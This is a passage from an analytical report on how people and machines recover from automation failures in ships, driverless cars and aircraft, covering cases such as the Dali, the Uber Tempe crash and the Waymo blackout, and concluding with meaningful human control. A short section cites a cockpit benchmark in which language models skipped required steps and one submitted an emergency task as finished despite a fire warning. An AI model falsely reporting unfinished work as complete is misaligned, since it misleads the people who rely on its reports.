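In August 2019, Navy officials announced that mechanical controls would replace the destroyers' touch screens from summer 2020, according to Professional Mariner. A physical control is probably easier to find and use under pressure. But it does not by itself show the crew which station has control, so they still need clear procedures for transferring it.

### Which aviation lessons apply at sea

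In a statement attached to the Dali report, board member Michael Graham points out that aviation's safety management rules require a company to assess the risks of a change before making it, while the shipping code does not. The Dali's fuel system was a good candidate for such an assessment, since the 2020 work left its generators with pumps that the crew later stopped using. Graham thinks a fuller safety system could have caught many of the ship's problems. This is plausible, but Synergy's existing system already required the company to identify risks, and it still missed the flushing pump. A formal assessment can also rest on an untested assumption, as happened with the 737 MAX.

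Ships move more slowly than aircraft, but this only partly helps their crews. Four minutes is a long time for an airline crew with a controllable aircraft, but the Dali slowed only from 8.9 to 6.4 knots in that time, even after its bow had begun to scrape through the mud. A crew may have hours to restore power in open water, but in a channel the time available depends mostly on how close the ship is to something it can hit.

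Ships can arrange help that doesn't depend on their own electricity, such as a tug. One of the tugs that helped the Dali leave the dock was an escort tug, built to stay with a moving ship. It left 17 minutes before the blackout, as was normal in Baltimore. Nobody has shown that it could have kept the Dali away from the pier, but it would have been a more independent backup than another pump on the ship's electrical network.

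Using local manual controls, the Dali's engineers could also close a breaker or restart a pump without knowing what had caused the blackout, options that airline crews often lack. But someone had to be nearby, know which machine needed attention and reach it in time. Ships without crews would need other ways to do this work, even if people on shore had meaningful control of them. Hoem and colleagues report that a small version of an autonomous ferry ran into the harbour during early tests in Norway after its positioning system failed. They recommend identifying the hazards in every transfer between human and automatic control, with a fallback procedure for each. The John S. McCain's crew needed the same precaution for a transfer of control between two people on the same bridge.

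## Automated cars: recovery by a driver, by the car, or by remote staff

A car can stop almost anywhere within seconds, a fallback the Dali lacked. From 60 km/h, fairly firm braking stops it in about four seconds and 35 metres. But stopping can block a road or leave the car in fast traffic, so someone or something has to decide whether and where to stop, and when to move again. Depending on the car, the driver makes these decisions or the software does, with or without help from remote staff.

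### How quickly drivers take over

With partial automation, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment. At the next level, conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of partial and higher automation with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the request, or from a visible hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

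The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what made drivers faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
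| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so a driver who took over slowly might have been able to do so faster. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, while the average in the most urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues examined was 2.25 seconds. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds as a challenge for designers, but those times come from an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton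 that put drivers under no time pressure.

A better reason to worry about slow drivers is that the figures are averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals can take much longer and that collisions come from these outliers. Another reason is that nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The faster second takeover is also a bad sign for rare failures, since a driver on the road will usually be facing one for the first time.

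Takeover time also does not measure what the driver does next. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into another lane still has a short takeover time. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits the meta-analysis with showing that drivers given more time respond more slowly but perform better. Zhang and colleagues did not measure quality, however, and the finding about it comes from an earlier review they describe, which covered eleven studies. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. Ten seconds seemed adequate according to another review.

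### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

Ten seconds is also the minimum in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between opposing traffic. The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to *UN R157* from GlobalAutoRegs, a regulatory database. GlobalAutoRegs describes one of the later amendments, adopted in 2025, as dealing with lane changes and terminology, so it probably did not change the ten-second minimum.

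When the car detects a situation it cannot handle, it must warn the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It switches off any film or game on its own screens and keeps driving. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel. If the driver does not take over, the car waits until at least ten seconds after the first warning, then begins a **minimum risk manoeuvre**, normally a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

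At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the road ahead is clear, an inattentive driver therefore has at least 19 seconds before the car stops.

This is generous compared with 2.72 seconds, but the slowest drivers need the extra time. Suppose takeover times average three seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses common in reaction times. About three drivers in 1,000 would then need more than ten seconds. The standard deviation is invented, but the exact proportion matters less than what happens to those drivers, whose cars would simply start to slow down. The regulation also requires the car to avoid obstacles itself while it waits for the driver,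 by emergency braking if necessary.

The car must also check beforehand that a driver is available. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds, and issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. Air France 447's computers were not required to check whether anyone was ready before the autopilot disconnected.

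The ten seconds do not apply to every failure. After a severe one, such as the loss of power or brakes, the car may begin stopping at once, and the regulation allows for it no longer meeting the other requirements. Manufacturers must declare which failures they treat this way. The regulation also requires the car to recognize every situation in which it needs the driver. This is much harder than meeting a ten-second timer, because the timer starts only once the car has detected the problem.

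### The failure that the Uber car did not announce

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a paid operator behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's investigation found that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path.

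The software calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to prevent dangerous reactions to false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system drove. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. She turned the wheel just before the car hit and braked just after.

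Experiments on takeover requests measure response time from the warning, but in Tempe the car gave no warning until 5.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have been too late for an average driver, even in the most urgent conditions that Zhang and colleagues studied. To give the operator a reasonable chance, the software would have had to recognize the danger seconds earlier, and it could then have braked by itself.

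Only someone already watching the road could have corrected this failure. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Both criticisms are fair. Uber had previously put two people in each car, but was now relying on one person to watch a system that usually worked, for hours at a time. Laboratory experiments had shown long before that people do this badly.

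### When a car stops and then moves again

If drivers are unreliable at this, an alternative is for the car to recover by itself. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed what this requires. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

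According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor side impact, since a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the car's sensors had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs, but that the software neither classified nor tracked her. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

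The car detected the collision within moments, and its brakes and steering worked, but its diagnosis was wrong, so the recovery itself caused further harm. MCAS did the same when it lowered the nose of an aircraft that was not stalling. Such errors are a reason to prefer the simplest manoeuvre when the software has conflicting evidence, and to require stronger evidence for moving after a collision than for stopping.

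Regulation 157 has a rule of this kind. A car that has stopped at the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre may not move away without manual input. The rule would have prevented the second movement of Cruise's car if the car had been subject to it and had treated its first stop as the end of the manoeuvre. But the rule needs a driver to provide the input, and a driverless taxi has none. Staying put is also not always right. The regulation lets a car exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, presumably because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous.

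California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had not properly disclosed the second movement. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. As with the A320 computers, one correction could reach a whole fleet quickly, but it came only after someone had been hurt.

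### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote staff can still help a driverless taxi, and companies give them different amounts of control. At Waymo, the largest American operator, "fleet response" agents respond to queries from the car's software, according to iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. An agent might confirm that a junction is safe to cross, and the car then does the driving. In this unusual division of the recovery steps, the car detects the problem and carries out the solution, while the person helps only with the diagnosis.

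Help from remote staff suits a stationary car with an unusual problem. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the software did not detect the problem in time to send a request for help. It also requires a working data link and a free staff member, and a single event can make both unavailable.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the street, some in the middle of junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

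Waymo gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Signals began to fail around noon, and for hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 and sent cars back to their depots or had them park. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

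The 96 per cent figure covers only cars that had already stood still for two minutes, and Waymo does not say how many requests its staff answered sooner, so it is not a recovery rate. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so dividing the number of stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This is probably a count of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

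### Why the queue grew so quickly

Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a company has 400 cars on the road and 20 remote staff, who each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every 40 minutes, so the staff receive ten a minute. They are idle three-quarters of the time, and a car almost never has to wait.

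Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every four minutes of driving. If all 400 cars were moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, two and a half times what the staff can answer. Cars begin to accumulate at junctions, and about 150 are standing still within four minutes. The queue does eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. From then on,

*cars standing still = cars in service − (answers per minute × minutes driven between requests)*

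which here is 400 − (40 × 4), or 240 cars. Each waits six minutes for every four minutes of driving.

| | Cars standing still | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | About 5 | 30 seconds |
| Power cut | 240 | 6 minutes |
| Power cut, twice as many staff | 80 | 1 minute |
| Power cut, half as many requests from each car | 80 | 2 minutes |
| Power cut, half as many cars | 40 | 1 minute |

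A power cut affects hundreds of cars at once, even though each is working as designed, so their requests are not independent. If they were, the number in any minute would almost never rise from ten to more than 40. A company that had planned for ordinary days would have thought 20 people were enough.

The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that a car can leave as soon as it gets an answer. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Answering a boxed-in car takes 30 seconds and doesn't get any car moving. The calculation also assumes that the data link works, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut took down mobile networks as well as traffic lights.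 Waymo blames the surge in requests, and no published figures show how much the networks contributed.

### Fixes and rules after the outage

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dead signals surge. An earlier alert would have let the company take cars off the road sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described a way of prioritizing urgent problems. Reducing requests is probably the most effective of these measures, but Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution, and cars that request fewer of them must make the right decision on their own more often. The company has not published how often staff told a car not to proceed, which would show how much safety the confirmations provided.

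Waymo and its regulators disagree about how much remains to be done. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the Commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". In its filing three weeks later, the company said the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the Commission needed to address in its new rules. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case, and that police and firefighters should not have to move its cars. Waymo agreed that they should not have to, but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

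In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first UN rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, monitor how the cars perform on the road and record safety data. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, in which no passenger could take over.

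Matching a competent driver is a standard for individual cars, and a fleet can meet it on nearly every trip but still jam a city during a power cut. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable in San Francisco, where an earthquake could cut the power, overload the phone network and block streets all at once, when ambulances most need the roads. A company could test part of its response by cutting off remote help to a group of cars on a closed course and seeing whether they clear the road by themselves.

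## How integration changes the chance of recovery

The power cut in San Francisco affected hundreds of Waymo cars at once because they depended on the same traffic signals and remote staff. Most of the aircraft and ship failures also spread through something shared, such as a sensor, a power supply or a computer. But shared parts and data let machines find and correct faults that no person could have corrected in time.

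| Case | What failed | What depended on it | How people learned of it | Their means of correction | Time available | Who or what recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Airspeed probes | Autopilot, automatic throttle, stall protection, displays, stall warning | Messages listing consequences, not the cause | Working flight controls | 46 seconds to the long stall warning, over 4 minutes to impact | Nobody |
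| 737 MAX, three flights | One angle-of-attack sensor | MCAS, stick shaker, speed and altitude displays | Conflicting alerts, moving trim | Electric trim, cutout switches, trim wheel | Minutes overall, seconds for each MCAS movement | Crew on one flight, nobody on two |
| JetBlue 1230 | Probably a flight-control computer | Elevators and ailerons | Nose dropped | Sidestick, but no time to use it | 4 to 5 seconds | Autopilot |
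| Air India 2379 | Hydraulic pressure, or its measurement | Elevators and ailerons | Nose rose, sidestick had no effect | None until pressure returned | About 5 seconds | Pressure returned by itself |
| United 232 | All three hydraulic systems | Normal flight controls | Explosion, then no response | Thrust of two engines | About 44 minutes | Crew, in part: 184 of 296 survived |
| Qantas 32 | Engine, then fuel tanks and cables | Fuel system, sensors, computers | Stream of fault messages | Damaged but sufficient controls | About an hour and three-quarters | Crew |
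| Lufthansa 1829 | Two of three angle-of-attack sensors | Envelope protection | Nose dropped against commands | Switches that removed the false data | Ample, once level | Crew |
| Dali | Contact of one wire | Steering, engine cooling, fuel pump, lights | Darkness and alarms | Breakers and pumps worked by hand | 4 minutes 9 seconds | Crew and machine restored power, but not the engine |
| John S. McCain | No part; steering had moved to another station | Rudder control | Rudder did not respond | Steering from the other station | Until about 30 seconds before collision | Nobody in time |
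| Uber, Tempe | Classification of a pedestrian | Path prediction, braking | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Brakes and steering wheel | 5.6 seconds | Nobody |
| Waymo, San Francisco | City power supply | Traffic signals, hundreds of cars, remote staff | Surge of requests | Answering requests, fetching cars | Hours | Mostly the cars |

The number of functions that shared the failed part does not distinguish the cases that ended well from those that ended badly. Qantas 32 landed safely after losing parts of more systems than almost any other aircraft here, while the Tempe car's error affected two functions and killed someone. On the three flights that crews fully rescued, the pilots had working controls and many minutes to use them. The Lion Air 610 pilots also had both for a while, so these advantages do not guarantee recovery.

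### How shared parts make recovery harder

Sharing components is most harmful when one fault disables both a function and its backup. On Air France 447, ice disabled the stall protection and weakened the stall warning meant to replace it. The pump that supplied fuel to the Dali's generators ran on their electricity, so the first blackout led to the second.

A single fault can also produce more symptoms than a crew can sort through. Mohrmann writes that the cockpit display on Qantas 32 listed 53 faults, whereas a training scenario that good crews find hard may have two or three.

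In other cases, functions that make sense separately combine to hide evidence of a failure. Mohrmann describes a West Air Sweden jet that crashed in 2016 after one of its attitude sensors failed during a night flight. The captain's display falsely showed the nose rising fast. A message briefly warned that the two pilots' displays disagreed, but as the false angle grew, the captain's display switched to a mode that removes clutter in extreme attitudes. This removed the warning, which was the best evidence that the display was wrong, and added a cue to push the nose down. The captain did so, and the aircraft hit the ground less than two minutes later.

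The symptoms of a failure can also differ from those crews have practised handling. Boeing expected pilots to treat a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer. Mohrmann points out that a runaway turns the trim wheel loudly and continuously, while MCAS moved it in separate bursts.

*SE208*, a document from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (a US government and industry group), reports that 15 of 18 loss-of-control events involved poor awareness of the state of the aircraft's systems. This fits the cases above, but the count excludes flights where crews were equally confused but kept control.

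Losing independent controls is a separate problem, because a correct diagnosis doesn't solve it. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches to disconnect MCAS, but those switches also disconnected their own electric trim. ALPA Japan's *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, a pilots' position paper, calls for crews to be able to disengage any malfunctioning system completely and regain manual control. That is a good rule when the faulty function has its own switch and the manual controls don't depend on it. The crew of United 232 had nothing to disengage, and they reached the runway only because engine thrust didn't depend on hydraulic pressure.

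Integration shortens the time available for recovery mainly when the machine acts on the fault. A computer can move an aircraft's elevator far enough to throw people out of their seats before a pilot has understood what is happening, as on JetBlue 1230 and Qantas 72. In other cases, the surroundings limited the time. The Dali's crew had little time because the ship was close to the bridge, and the shared power supply left them with more systems to restart in that time. Integration therefore makes some systems more tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, but not all.

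### How the same links help

A computer can cross-check sensors only if it receives data from all of them. The redesigned MCAS compares the readings of two angle-of-attack sensors, and would have switched itself off on all three MAX flights. Cross-checking fails when the faulty sensors give similar readings, as they did on Lufthansa 1829.

Automatic systems isolate faults faster than any crew can. On JetBlue 1230, control probably passed from the suspect computer to the other one within seconds, although people were hurt during the change. Automatic restart helped on the Dali, whose standby generator restored high-voltage power much faster than the electrician could restore the low-voltage network by hand.

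Integration also lets a central display collect faults and put them in order. The best evidence on these alerts is Perez Gago's MIT thesis, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (2025), which analyses investigation reports from 2000 to 2024. Crews were more likely to respond appropriately to an electrical or hydraulic failure when they first learned of it from a central alert message. These messages made no substantial difference when instrument and navigation, fuel or autoflight systems failed. A comparison with a study of the 1990s shows a similar pattern. Crews' responses to hydraulic and electrical failures improved, while their responses to instrument and autoflight failures were poor in both periods.

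A likely reason is that the crew can learn nearly everything they need to know from a message naming a failed pump. A false sensor reading, however, may produce a list of functions that have stopped, while the sensor still seems to work. Air France 447's display had this weakness. Perez Gago also found that crews had trouble with faults whose signs were delayed or subtle, and with dependencies they did not expect.

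Machines could also warn people before reaching their limits. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, object that current autopilots disengage when they become ineffective, which may be the worst moment for a pilot to take over. They propose showing the pilot how much control the autopilot has left. For each control surface, at any moment,

*reserve = 1 − (control in use ÷ maximum control)*

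If an elevator can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is using 18 to hold the aircraft level, the reserve is 10 per cent. A gauge showing this reserve would reveal the kind of hidden compensation that worried Bainbridge. In one version of the scheme, the pilot takes over when the reserve runs low. In the other, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot gives it two estimates, including how much the damage has weakened the controls.

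In simulations with people at the controls, both schemes followed the intended path more closely and kept more control in reserve. This is an early result, since the participants were one airline pilot and several university students. The simulated fault was a weakened control surface. A gauge of this kind would not have revealed a frozen angle-of-attack sensor, because the computers would have used the false reading to calculate how much control they needed.

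### When fewer failures are worth a lower chance of recovery

Integration can make failures rarer but recovery less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple design fails once every 100,000 hours, that people or the machine correct 99 per cent of its failures, and that each uncorrected failure causes an accident. An integrated replacement fails a tenth as often.

| Invented design | Failures in 10 million hours | Share recovered | Accidents in 10 million hours |
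|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Integrated, poor recovery | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Integrated, break-even | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Integrated, recovery unchanged | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |

The integrated design is five times as dangerous if only half its failures are recovered, and safer than the simple one if the share is above 90 per cent. In general,

*unrecovered share at break-even = old unrecovered share × (old failure rate ÷ new failure rate)*

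which here is 1 per cent × 10, or 10 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how often people corrected failures before. If integration cuts failures tenfold and people had corrected 99.9 per cent of the simple design's failures, they would need to correct at least 99 per cent of the integrated design's to do as well overall. If they had corrected only 90 per cent, the integrated design would break even with no recovery at all. Integration is therefore easiest to justify for failures that people already handle badly, and riskiest for those they nearly always correct.

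But a designer cannot choose the failure rate and the recovery rate separately, because more reliable automation tends to make its supervisor worse at intervening. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, calls this problem the "automation conundrum". An engineer who cuts failures tenfold should therefore test how much the crew's recovery rate falls.

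### Was Perrow right?

Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable partly because no organization can meet the demands of both tight coupling and interactive complexity. Tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses because there is no time for discussion, but interactively complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise.

Engineers can reply that redundancy makes the dangerous combinations of failures extremely rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two channels fails once in 1,000 flights. If they fail independently, both fail on one flight in a million. But if 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, both fail about once in 20,000 flights, some 50 times as often. Redundancy is still well worth having, since the second channel makes total failure about 20 times rarer than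 it would be with one channel. However, an engineer who multiplied the two rates would underestimate the chance of total failure by a factor of about 50, because the calculation ignores the kind of hidden connection that Perrow emphasized.

The reply from **high-reliability research** focuses on people. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at Berkeley, began studying organizations that did hazardous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that staff checked one another's work and trained constantly, and that when the pace rose, authority moved from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem. If so, an organization can be centralized at some times and flexible at others.

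This is a good answer to Perrow's claim about organizations, but it is less convincing as evidence about rare component failures. A carrier's crew handles aircraft every day and gets constant feedback, while an airline pilot may encounter a blocked pitot probe once in a career or never. Air traffic control is also a doubtful counterexample because, as Dulac and colleagues argued, its designers loosened the coupling.

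Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is also a weak prediction unless it comes with a rate, because one accident in 10,000 hours and one in 10 million would both confirm it. Even the long decline in fatal airline accidents therefore does not contradict it.

The cases support a narrower version of Perrow's theory. Complexity did less harm on Qantas 32, where the crew had time to work through the failure. Time helped less on Lion Air 610, where the crew could not find the cause. United 232 fits the theory poorly because its crew had time and knew what was wrong, but had no control strong enough to land the aircraft. Perrow's two properties describe how hard a failure is to diagnose and how little time there is to respond, but predicting whether a crew can recover also requires knowing whether they have the means to act.

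### Brittle crews, opaque machines

In an argument about brittle crews, Mohrmann distinguishes two reasons why diagnosis may be getting harder. Crews may have become less adaptable than designers assume, so that even a known fault baffles them, or the aircraft may have become so interconnected that the fault is obscure. The first problem calls mainly for different training, and the second for displays that show more of what the aircraft is doing.

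The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Mohrmann interprets Air France 447 both ways, because the loss of airspeed was confusing but Airbus had briefed airlines about this kind of failure a year earlier.

Mohrmann proposes that pilots start by assuming they don't understand a failure, then switch to a set procedure once the situation is clear. They would use checklist steps partly to find out what is wrong, and would give themselves more time early on, for instance by entering a holding pattern.

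The loss of AirAsia flight 8501 in 2014 fits this view poorly. The system that limits the rudder's travel had malfunctioned 23 times on that aircraft in the previous year, and during the flight a cracked solder joint repeatedly set off a warning about it. The crew followed the prescribed reset at first, but when the warning appeared for the fourth time, the captain used a circuit breaker to reset two flight computers, apparently copying something maintenance staff had done on the ground. This put the aircraft into alternate law and manual control. A small rudder deflection rolled the aircraft without the pilots noticing, and it stalled and crashed.

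The captain adapted, in a sense, by no longer relying on the procedure and trying something else. Mohrmann replies that the captain adapted without thinking enough about the risks. That is fair, but if improvisation counts as good sensemaking when it works and as poorly supported when it fails, no accident can count against the theory. To test it, researchers would need to train some crews this way and compare them with others in the simulator on failures neither group had seen.

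McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in their review *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the management of these errors into detecting, understanding and correcting them. They group the influences on this work by whether they come from the automation, the person or the task, and add "emergent" ones that arise when the three combine. In these terms integration is a property of the automation, but its effect will depend on who is using the machine and what else they have to do. The same shared sensor may therefore be harmless when an experienced crew is cruising but disastrous when a busy crew is near the ground. McBride and colleagues also concluded that error management with automation was not well understood, and more recent studies have only partly changed that.

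### Learned components that fail without breaking

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. It can give a wrong answer while every chip and line of code works as intended. The machine then has no broken part to detect, and identical copies of the component may give the same wrong answer.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. It analyses 557 failed attempts by four models, whose success rates ranged from 12 to 59 per cent. The models skipped required steps, misread instruments or acted against what the instruments showed. One left the standby battery off while restoring electrical power because it wrongly thought this was part of the fire procedure. Another read an electrical-fire warning and then submitted the task as finished. These were general-purpose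 models, so their success rates are a poor guide to software built and certified for a cockpit. But the errors would be hard for a pilot to catch, since at least some came with a plausible reason.

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) identified the underlying difficulty with relying on a person to take control when an automated function cannot cope, as safety cases for aircraft had done. Learned software is hard to verify or diagnose, and a change in the outside world may alter what it does. A handover is of little use if neither the machine nor the pilot can tell that it is needed.

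EASA's rules on this are unfinished. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for AI that assists or cooperates with people. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* lists the four parts of the guidance behind the rules: analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process, explainability and mitigation of safety risks. It treats the opacity of learned models as a source of risk that can remain after development and needs mitigation. It also describes the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for such systems.

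An earlier issue of EASA's concept paper has separate chapters on managing errors and managing failures. This division is sensible because a monitor that checks only for broken parts would miss a wrong answer from a working model. In June 2026 EASA extended the paper to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Explanations can't protect an aircraft if nobody is there to read them, and even an attentive pilot could not have read one during the five seconds of the JetBlue upset. An independent check on the output, like the F-16's simple monitor, seems much more promising for failures that fast.

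### Why the cases cannot settle the question

No published study seems to have measured recoverability against the degree of integration. Perez Gago comes closest, with the encouraging main result that crews of newer generations of aircraft responded appropriately to a higher percentage of failures. But newer aircraft differ from older ones in other ways besides integration, including their alerts and crew training. An appropriate response is also not the same as a recovery, and investigation reports leave out most failures that ended well.

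In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of two degrees of automation in simulated air traffic control. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people resolved it faster if they had been using the lower degree. This agrees with the older experiments, but these experiments varied how much of the work the machine did. A machine can do much of the work even if its parts share nothing, so the results don't directly show how integration affects recovery.

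In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (2023), a set of case studies for the FAA, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra examined 20 voluntary reports and five accidents. They noticed that pilots find it hard to decide when to stop troubleshooting and plan a diversion, and that experience helped while time pressure hurt. But the FAA had chosen the accidents, and the researchers did not quantify the pilots' responses. They called their own observations "somewhat speculative".

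The comparison of cases at the start of this section has the same weakness. Most of them are well known because they ended badly or nearly did. Suppose integration raises the recovery rate from 95 to 98 per cent. Out of 1,000 failures in integrated aircraft, 20 would still end in accidents, and investigators might find that shared parts had contributed to all 20. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that integration was the problem, although it had prevented 30 accidents. The cases can show how a shared part kept a particular crew from recovering, but not how often this happens or whether a less integrated design would have done better.

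A simulator experiment could answer part of the question by giving the same failure to crews in two versions of a cockpit, one with shared sensors and one with separate sensors. By the usual statistical standards, it would need roughly 100 crews for each version to distinguish a recovery rate of 99 per cent from the break-even rate of 90 per cent, while the Dutch fuel-leak study had only ten crews.

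## Whether human control is meaningful when a failure cannot be corrected

If a crew in such an experiment could not save the aircraft whatever they did, most people would say the crew had lost control of it. But other people chose the sensors, wrote the software and approved the design, and nearly every flight with the same equipment arrives safely. Whether the aircraft is under meaningful human control therefore depends on whose control counts, over what, and at what moment. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the term still has no universally accepted definition, and the main proposed definitions differ on some of the failures described above.

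### Information, time and power for the operator

The earliest accounts concern the person using the system. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, takes the basic requirements from work by Roff and Moyes on autonomous weapons. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works and the setting it will operate in. Someone must be able to act and intervene in time, and must be accountable to some standard. Liu and Xu's shorter version requires that people can make informed choices soon enough to get the result they want or limit the harm.

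These conditions amount to information, time and the power to intervene, which a crew also needs to notice, diagnose and correct a failure. On this account, a crew that cannot recover from a failure has usually lost meaningful control too.

Calvert also describes three ways to control a weapon, taken from Amoroso and Tamburrini. In "boxed autonomy" a person restricts the system to certain conditions. In "denied autonomy" a person controls every critical event, and in "supervised autonomy" a person watches throughout and steps in when necessary. Automated lane keeping is boxed, since it is allowed only on certain roads. An airliner on autopilot is supervised, so its safety depends on the kind of monitoring that people do badly.

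### Tracking and tracing

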